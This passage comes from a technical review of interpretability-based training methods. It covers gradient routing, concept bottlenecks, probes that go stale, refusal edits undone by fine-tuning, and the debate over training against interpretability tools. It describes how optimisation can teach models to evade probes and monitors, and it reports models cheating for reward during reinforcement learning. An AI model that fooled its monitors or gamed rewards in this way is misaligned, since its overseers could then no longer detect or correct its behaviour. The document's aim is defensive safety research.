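| From neuron 2 to the score | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Gradient routing protects the weight into neuron 1 but not the weight out of it, which comes after the masked point. Training on the text can therefore still make the network rely on neuron 1 when it scores pirate answers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called selective gradient masking that protects both weights. It computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. Earlier layers keep their full gradient, whereas masking at an activation blocks part of it.

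Gradient routing lets training update neuron 2, so the network can learn the lesson in full and the developer can delete it afterwards. Gradient projection instead blocks updates along the pirate direction for every text.

### The 2024 experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and digits 5 to 9 to the other. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image each time. The split wouldn't happen without routing, because an autoencoder trained on only one of the two sets can encode the other set well too.

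They then trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient on all but one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" was more closely aligned with that dimension than any other token's. The next closest were other place names, including Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which the researchers had routed. Adding a single number to the dimension made the model write about California. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors, which may be enough to explain why the other place names also aligned with the dimension.

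For removing a capability, the researchers proposed a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the unwanted texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, if necessary below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on other texts to repair the damage.

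The researchers tested Expand, Route, Ablate on a 28-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the removal hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

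In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. A selective effect appeared only after fine-tuning on web text. Even after they then retrained the model on two virology texts, its loss on virology stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

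### Absorption and incomplete labels

A developer who had labeled every pirate text could leave those texts out of training. Routing is more attractive when some labels are missing, because what the network learns from related unlabeled texts also ends up mostly in the assigned part, even though those texts may update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

Suppose training on labelled texts has already made neuron 2 supply 0.8 of the target score of 1 for pirate texts. The error on an unlabelled pirate text is then 0.2 instead of 1. The gradients are proportional to this error, so the text changes neuron 1's weights only a fifth as much as it otherwise would. Preventative steering works for the same reason. The gradient of an output weight is also proportional to its neuron's activation, so if neuron 2 is more active than neuron 1, its output weight changes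 more. If the labelled texts had been filtered out of training instead, the unlabelled text would change the whole network at full strength.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns outside the assigned part. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and routed the labelled Spanish to the assigned weights. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deleting the assigned weights, they compared the model's loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on various amounts of it. The routed model had learned about as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. For filtering, it is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on all the unlabelled Spanish.

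Spanish is an easy case because it has many tokens of its own. The true leakage may also be higher than reported, because the figures omit a correction that the researchers used elsewhere to avoid superficially high losses after deletion. Their test on English Wikipedia is more realistic, because the labels came from an ordinary topic classifier and articles on other subjects also contain biology. Deleting the weights assigned to biology removed more biology knowledge than training without any of the biology articles did. It also removed more than training without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles, and the model kept more of its knowledge of the other three subjects.

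Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, got a similar result at 800 million parameters with only half of the training data labeled. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On the subjects they meant to remove, the routed model scored 0.60 and the filtered model 0.85. Even the routed model's score is well above zero, probably because general knowledge of English and science helps with any technical text.

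It is less clear why routing works so well when labels are missing. In the bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish mainly updated the weights assigned to Spanish, as absorption predicts, but the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not find such a clear separation in their exploratory tests. They distinguish smaller updates overall from a larger share of the updates going to the assigned part, and describe their evidence for the larger share as weak.

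### Costs and relearning in pretraining

In the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters and assigned biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They updated only these parts when training on labelled biology articles, and switched them off for a sample of other articles so that the model learned to work without them. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the training compute.

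They then tried to teach the models biology again:

| Method | Steps to reach the ordinary model's loss on biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The routed model was about as hard to reteach as one that had never seen the articles. Its slightly worse general ability may explain some of this resistance. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model stopped early at the same level of general ability, the two relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

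Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to every MLP layer. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A virology text always updates the virology module and updates the shared weights half the time, so that some knowledge of virology enters the shared weights too. A developer can then choose which modules to switch on for each user.

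Training one such model takes as much compute as training an ordinary one, whereas filtering requires five separate runs to provide the same five sets of subjects. GRAM resisted retraining on about half a million tokens per removed subject roughly as well as filtering did. Its results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once.

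With complete labels, a simpler method did as well as GRAM. It trains a model on filtered data, then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when labels were missing, and its modules worked together, while the adapters generally interfered with each other when several were on at once. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives instruction tuning, which a developer would normally do next.

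### Adding removable parts to an existing model

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for each new concept. REX, from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX has four steps:

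1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router picks more often for hazardous texts than for general ones. Copy them, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous texts update only the copies and general texts only the original experts, while extra losses teach the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

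The table shows accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, on which random guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
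| Same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies, then copies deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU without REX, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

Deleting the copies removed only 16% to 35% of the accuracy above guessing, so most of the knowledge was still in the original parts. RMU then removed much of that knowledge. But adding the copies back to the cleaned Qwen model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. REX seems to have put a nearly complete copy of the knowledge in the new experts without fully removing it from the old ones.

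Jin and colleagues emphasise the result of fine-tuning with the copies in place, so that they can absorb the new hazardous knowledge before being deleted. Only the original developer can do this. Someone who downloads the released model has no copies to attach, so the fourth row better reflects what happens when they fine-tune it. In that row, Qwen's accuracy nearly doubles to 63.0%, though this is still below the 78.3% for RMU alone.

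Ward and colleagues use routing to remove a behaviour rather than knowledge. Their method, GRAFT, targets the cheating that models sometimes learn during reinforcement learning to get a higher reward. It adds two adapters to a frozen model, and a monitor flags some of the cheating during training. Flagged answers update only the "forget" adapter, while other answers update both. The model also trains with the forget adapter off in a separate environment without opportunities to cheat. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

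Researchers tested GRAFT on an arithmetic game with Qwen3-8B and a monitor that caught only one kind of cheating. After they deleted one of the model's two adapters, it almost never cheated and solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they instead updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so routing the updates between adapters was essential. GRAFT also led to less cheating than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

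They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding examples. Half of the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating examples were labeled. When told to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods differed little. Each result comes from a single training run. GRAFT's main weakness is that unflagged answers update both adapters, so part of a useful skill can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

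### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make predictions through units that each represent a named concept. The first part of the network turns an input $x$ into a list of concept scores $c$, and the second part predicts the answer $y$ from those scores alone. Training adds a loss for wrong concept scores to the usual loss for wrong answers. The toy network with one neuron for correct arithmetic and one for pirate speech is in effect a concept bottleneck model.

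Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin also introduced in 2020, does something similar inside an image classifier. One layer rescales its activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, then rotates them so that example images of the first concept score as high as possible on the first axis, those of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. Because the axes are perpendicular, the named concepts cannot outnumber the layer's dimensions, as they could in superposition.

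A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything a model needs to write text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues therefore added a channel with no named concepts and a penalty that pushes its contents to be perpendicular to the named ones.

There are two ways a network can carry information that its units' names don't reflect. First, a named unit can carry information about something other than its concept, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls concept leakage. Suppose a pirate unit gives 0.9 for short pirate answers and 0.8 for long ones. Both scores correctly indicate pirate speech, but the difference between them also gives the next layer information about length. Second, the unnamed channel can carry information about a named concept. If "matey" gets 2 points of its score from the pirate unit and 3 from the unnamed channel, switching off the unit leaves the 3 points.

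### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a large language model from the company Guide Labs, has such a bottleneck. To label the training data, the company extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. It then trained a model to label more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

The bottleneck sits between the last transformer layer and the output matrix. From the activation $h$, it computes a strength for each named concept and adds up the concepts' vectors $e_c$:

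$$p_c = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c), \qquad f = \sum_c p_c\, e_c.$$

In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), the model combines this sum with a similar one for unsupervised concepts. It then removes the concept information from the activation to get a residual, and adds the concept information back. Because the output matrix $W$ is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the residual. For example, the pirate concept contributes $p_c\, e_c^\top W_y$ to the score of token $y$.

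The split can be exact even when the concepts explain little. For example, they might contribute 2 points of a score of 10 and the residual 8. Guide Labs therefore treats the share that the concepts cover as a separate requirement. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study of the model, counts 33,732 concept vectors for activations with 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors must overlap. Suppressing one concept can therefore affect tokens that belong to another.

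Guide Labs reports that the bottleneck makes up 4% of the parameters. In its scaling experiments, the bottleneck caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with compute. The company says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scaling experiments are better evidence of the bottleneck's effect on efficiency because they compare models with and without it, while the models in the benchmark comparison also differ in their data and training.

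Adebayo, the company's chief executive, says in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, and that this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. Suppressing concepts in this way steers a finished model, so the result does not show that a developer could use the same units to control what later fine-tuning teaches.

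There is little independent evidence, and it is less favourable. *Interpretability without actionability* concludes that interpretability methods cannot correct a language model's errors even when the model's internal representations are nearly perfect. But the paper describes Steerling's concept library as medical, which conflicts with Guide Labs' account, so its description of the model may not be reliable.

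*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several small language models with bottlenecks, all trained from scratch, including one built like Steerling. All of them predicted their concepts accurately, but the Steerling-like model did worse than the researchers' own design. The researchers attribute this to its residual, which has less capacity because training pushes it to avoid concept information. Their design lets the residual reuse such information but keeps it from affecting the interpretable part. They also train the full model to respond to a changed concept as the interpretable part does, so that the residual does not absorb the change. The comparison tests the general design rather than Steerling-8B itself.

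### Compared with searching a finished model

| | Searching a finished model | Gradient routing | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | None for an SAE, examples for a direction | Part of the data on each chosen concept | Concept labels throughout the training data |
| Retraining | None to find the units | Pretraining, or further training with added parts | Pretraining, in Steerling's case |
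| Lost performance | None until someone intervenes | Compute penalty of 5% to 6% in Shilov and colleagues' test | Small, according to Guide Labs |
| What escapes the named units | Whatever the dictionary misses or splits | Whatever unlabelled data teach the shared weights | Extra information in the units, and the residual |

For intentional design, when the developer must name a concept matters as much as how much work a method takes. Routing and bottlenecks both require the developer to name a concept before the model learns it, whereas an SAE can help the developer find something the model learned that nobody expected. Adding a concept later takes little work with an SAE, but with pretraining methods it may mean training the model again from the start. REX and GRAFT reduce this work by routing into new parts of an existing model, at least for concepts that somebody can label.

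None of these approaches can cleanly separate concepts that share most of their content. When Jin and colleagues removed knowledge of hazardous biology, 57% to 75% of the drop in general-knowledge test scores came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the test. A bottleneck can label such concepts separately, but they still depend on the same earlier layers.

Discovery and routing could also work together. As in CAFT, a trial copy could reveal the unexpected concepts. The developer could then label some examples of them and route those examples in the real run. Because of absorption, the labels would not have to be complete. Ward and colleagues mention a blog post that removes the need for labels by using steering vectors to set up the two adapters. But this would bring back the original problem, because the routing would be only as good as the vector.

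## Whether the links survive training

A developer may describe the pirate direction correctly and test it on held-out texts, but that test covers only one set of weights. Training then changes those weights and can break the link through drift or evasion. In drift, the weights change for reasons unrelated to the link, and the unit's old description no longer fits. In evasion, training rewards the model for a lower reading, and the reading falls while the behaviour stays the same.

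Suppose half of a model's answers are in pirate speech. A probe gives 1 for these answers and 0 for the rest, so its average reading is 0.5. The table compares possible effects of further training.

| | Answers in pirate speech | Reading on a pirate answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intended change | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Drift | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Evasion | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

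In the drift row, the developer was training the model on something unrelated, such as tax law, so nothing pushed the reading down and it could as easily have gone up. In the evasion row, the developer was penalising the average reading. The penalty is the same as in the row for the intended change, so the developer can't tell the two outcomes apart from the training objective and has to count the pirate answers another way. Fitting a new probe to the changed model would fix the drift. If the penalty continues, though, the new probe comes under the same training pressure as the old one.

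### Features before and after fine-tuning

Goodfire describes change over time as perhaps the most challenging problem for intentional design, because tools become outdated if the meanings of a model's parts shift during training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes the features of a small model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, three on 2,000 examples each and the fourth on 50 examples of tool calls, and compared each with the original on held-out texts. The comparisons measured cosine similarity between raw activations and between the lists of feature strengths from an SAE trained on the original model.

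| Fine-tuning data | Raw activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives an even lower figure for logical inference at layer 22, 0.509. Most of the change came early. After 400 examples of logical inference, the similarity between features at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740.

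Chopra concludes that stable raw activations hide a large change in meaning. But the raw activations are less stable than they look, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of their length. The SAE's thresholds then magnify small differences. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1 switches off completely if its reading falls from 1.05 to 0.95.

The low similarity between features also doesn't show that their descriptions had become wrong. A model trained on refusals should use its refusal features differently, but "refusing a request" could still describe them accurately. Chopra took Neuronpedia's descriptions of the original model's features and did not test them again on the fine-tuned copies. Repeating a detection test on those copies, and measuring precision and recall, would show whether the features' meanings had changed.

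Two of Chopra's other findings need the same caution. Fine-tuning seemed to disturb features unrelated to the task. At layer 22 of the logical-inference copy, 40% of the most disturbed features concerned code, but that is only four features out of ten. Chopra also reports that refusal training mostly affects early layers, because 30 features switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But these totals are exactly ten for each direction of change that the analysis flagged, apparently because it looked up ten features per direction. The difference therefore reflects three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

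A penalty that keeps changes within the dictionary, like the one Morelli and colleagues used for CLIP, might limit the drift, but Chopra used no such penalty on the language models.

### Probes that go stale

Probes give clearer evidence, because a researcher can check an old probe against labels on the new model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and kept the probes unchanged while the models went through up to twelve kinds of update. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the same measure as AxBench's AUROC, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, caused a big drop in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning with small adapters caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases.

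The four probes were not equally fragile:

| Probe | Median AUC before the update | Big drops, all updates |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests or harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | 7.9% |

Probes that were weaker at the start failed more often. Geometry could explain part of this. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two round clouds of equal size. If training turns the concept's direction by an angle $\theta$, the distance between the clouds along the old probe shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. A strong probe starts with the clouds farther apart, so it can lose more of that distance before it fails. For example, a turn of 45 degrees would lower an AUC of 0.99 to 0.95, but an AUC of 0.85 to 0.77.

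The same geometry may reconcile Duan's results with *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which fitted harmfulness probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to instruction-tuned and distilled successors. The probes transferred even though the representations had rotated.

Findings vary even on the same set of test prompts. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest, but found that a refusal update with only 256 examples lowered standard probes' scores by 8.1 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will stay reliable after fine-tuning just because it did in someone else's test.

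The loss is often easy to repair. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still encoded the distinction, but in a different direction. Another method, which needs no labels, runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a map between the two sets of activations. It worked in all 111 stale cases on which Duan tried it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar repair in models that were still training. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and a fitted map restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift.

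A map can't restore information that the model no longer stores. The same paper also describes a failure of this kind, in which newly fitted probes lost accuracy too. A developer who reads concepts during a long training run would therefore need to recalibrate the tools repeatedly and check that the model still stores the concept.

### An edit that stayed while the behaviour returned

A direction can also lose its causal role while everything the developer did to it remains in place. One example is an ablation that a developer builds into the weights. If the matrix $W$ writes to the residual stream and $d$ is a direction of length 1, replacing $W$ with

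$$W' = W - dd^\top W$$

stops the matrix from writing anything along $d$. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used this edit, or a milder version of it, to suppress refusal in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned all the weights on general instruction data in which an estimated 0.1% of the answers were refusals.

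On average, the original models refused 90% of 100 harmful requests. The edit lowered this to 6%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 61%. By the researchers' measure, fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B refused 45% of the requests, Qwen3 14B refused 86%, and SOLAR 10.7B refused 62%, above its original 60%.

Training did not put back the deleted part of the weights, which would have been the obvious explanation. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions, but the change bore little resemblance to what the edit had removed.

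The researchers also strengthened a direction for short answers, which cut the average length from 108 tokens to 61. After the same fine-tuning, the average was 69 tokens. Three models kept the whole effect, and SOLAR lost all of it. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on other data, both edits kept nearly all of their effect. Because the data differed, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves the edits better than the earlier fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues think the edits weaken when the training data oppose them, but they did not test this by varying the number of refusals in the data.

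The result fits the linear model of fine-tuning. It is also the closest thing to experimental support for Goodfire's warning that models learn to work around a blocked direction, but the support is indirect because Glass and colleagues deleted the direction before training and did not block any updates. They also did not trace how refusal returned, or steer along $d$ again to test whether it still controlled refusal.

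A developer who wants to prevent a concept has to repeat the causal test after training, by steering or ablating the unit and measuring the behaviour. Checking that the edit is still in the weights is not enough. "Causes refusal" correctly described $d$ when the researchers chose it, but after fine-tuning $d$ may account for only a small part of what makes the model refuse. Bhalla and colleagues' refusal vector also lost some of its effect.

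### What a frozen copy protects

Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable, even if nobody intends this. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, found this when gradients passed through fixed probes into the model. Continually updating the probes worked much better. It substantially reduced harmful answers in models that had no safety training or had lost their refusals, and it made lying less common in Qwen3 14B. The chosen models kept at least 95% of their general ability. A newly trained probe then detected the unwanted property about as well as one trained on the original model.

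The new behaviour was sometimes different from what a developer would have asked for. When a user requested a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". The answer was harmless but was not a refusal, because the probe had only discouraged harm and had not specified that the model should refuse.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* avoids passing gradients through a probe. In this pipeline, which cut hallucinations by 58% when the trained model worked together with its probes, a probe scores how well the model corrects or withdraws a doubtful claim. The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model. If $h_0(x,y)$ is the frozen copy's activation on prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the probe's part of the reward is

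$$r(x,y) = f\big(h_0(x,y)\big).$$

This formula doesn't include the trained model's weights, so neither drift in the model nor changes to its activations can change the score of a given text. The model can raise its reward only by writing different text.

Goodfire's essay describes a single probe that supplied the reward and could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, but the paper used different probes for these two tasks. The monitoring probes found doubtful claims, and training never rewarded the model for changing their readings. On the trained model's own activations, they had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so out of 100 hallucinated claims they would catch 56, with about ten false alarms. This is evidence that the monitoring probes still worked despite drift, although we can't tell how much accuracy they lost in training from their earlier AUC of 0.94, which was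 measured under easier conditions.

There is less evidence on the reward probes themselves. Goodfire had the trained model write 32 responses to each doubtful claim and used the reward probes to choose the best, applying them to either the frozen copy or the trained model. The share of hallucinations that the chosen responses corrected or withdrew was essentially the same either way. So the reward probes still ranked responses usefully when applied to the model that had trained on their scores, but this was one training run of 360 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labeled the probes' training data and judged the results, so any consistent mistakes it makes would go unnoticed. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become cautious.

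*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar result from the same year. A probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable afterwards, even when the reward included its score, as long as no gradient passed through the probe.

A frozen copy doesn't protect against text that wrongly gets a high score. Goodfire says this could become a problem with further optimisation. The copy also lacks anything the trained model learns later, so it could treat a true statement as uncertain.

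A larger drawback for intentional design is that a frozen copy processes only the text, so its reward, like any reward computed from text, gives no access to the trained model's reasons. The copy may still judge text more accurately or with less compute than other methods.

### The dispute over training with interpretability tools

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, warned that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers need these tools to discover when a model misbehaves, and that a model trained on a tool's readings learns to defeat the tool. Goodfire's essay made this a dispute about a company's plans.

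A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) laid out the critics' reasoning. Developers who train on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check the activations. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing left to check, and the model may only have become harder to read. The commenter also expects companies to use any technique that seems to work unless somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

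Goodfire agrees that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. It proposes interventions that don't oppose what the data teach, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". Preventative steering is an example, because it supplies the trait instead of blocking it. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues more generally that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. If the model can do well on a task only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can do equally well by learning the behaviour the developer wants, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning that behaviour.

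Nanda also questions why internals should be a special case, since all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as a final test. He worries most about probes that developers keep retraining, because he expects these to produce models that no probe can read. The Zurich and Tübingen study is evidence against this for two properties in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but it doesn't show what would happen under much longer training.

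Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agrees with the critics about straightforward training of language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he defends a different design, based on the human brain. People feel good or bad about what they believe is happening to a distant friend, so something in the brain must turn beliefs into rewards. Byrnes argues that this works because rewards update desires, while beliefs are stored separately and change through prediction, so the reward never directly trains the beliefs it reads to become unreadable. A frozen copy provides a crude version of this separation, but it reads another model's activations, whereas Byrnes's design would read the beliefs of the system that acts. Commenters suggested that gradient routing might create this separation in a language model, if the model has weights for desires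 that don't also hold beliefs.

In a footnote of 13 February 2026, Byrnes narrowed his claim. The design would not directly create a deception that the probe misses, but if one arose by chance, the reward would reinforce it. The possible size of this effect could be estimated from the formula for the optimal model in reinforcement learning, $\pi_* \propto \pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bad, a probe catches 99% of them, and each caught answer loses one point of reward. If rewards are otherwise equal, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the caught answers disappear, while the missed ones rise from 0.1% to about 0.11% of all answers.

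| | Before training | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers the probe catches | 9.9% | 1.5% | 0.0005% |
| Bad answers the probe misses | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Share of bad answers caught | 99% | 93% | 0.4% |

The probe's rule stays fixed here, and the model learns no new strategies. With strong optimisation, bad answers become about 90 times rarer, as the developer wanted. But the probe detects almost none of those that remain, so it is useless as a check. Goodfire's claim about the behaviour and its critics' claim about the test can therefore both be right.

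### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire therefore proposes using one set of tools during training and another for testing before release. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition. Testing can use slower ones, such as activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) or AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

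A separate test tool helps only if it catches bad answers that the training tool misses. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, these make up nearly all the bad answers left after training. Suppose the test tool also caught 99% of bad answers before training. It will catch 99% of those left if the two tools miss cases independently, but hardly any if they miss the same ones. The 99% score doesn't show which is true, so developers should measure the test tool on the training tool's misses before training begins. This requires a lot of labelling, because at a miss rate of 1%, developers need about 10,000 bad answers to find 100 misses.

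Many available tools have similar blind spots. Linear probes, difference-of-means vectors and SAE features all read activations along directions, and a single direction can miss a concept that lies on a curve. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent things, and that this limits how different a test can be. It is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns. But some explainers that read activations, including Li and colleagues' and Meng and colleagues', were trained on descriptions of SAE features. An oracle trained this way could miss the same concepts the SAE misses.

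Probes built with the same method can hold up differently after training. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, researchers refitted probes after reinforcement learning on coding tasks with checkable answers. A probe for the task itself still separated cheating from honest code, while probes for deception in general did much worse. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would also break activation oracles. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers used new probes in their check, so it doesn't show whether the oracles would break either.

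Tests of behaviour don't depend on assumptions about directions. Counting refusals revealed the change that Glass and colleagues would have missed if they had only inspected the edited weights. But these tests miss bad behaviour unless they include inputs on which it appears.

A test tool can also lose its independence without supplying a reward or gradient, because retraining until a model passes selects for models whose flaws the tool misses. Suppose the tool wrongly passes 5% of bad models, and a developer whose method always produces bad models keeps retraining until one passes. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will pass.
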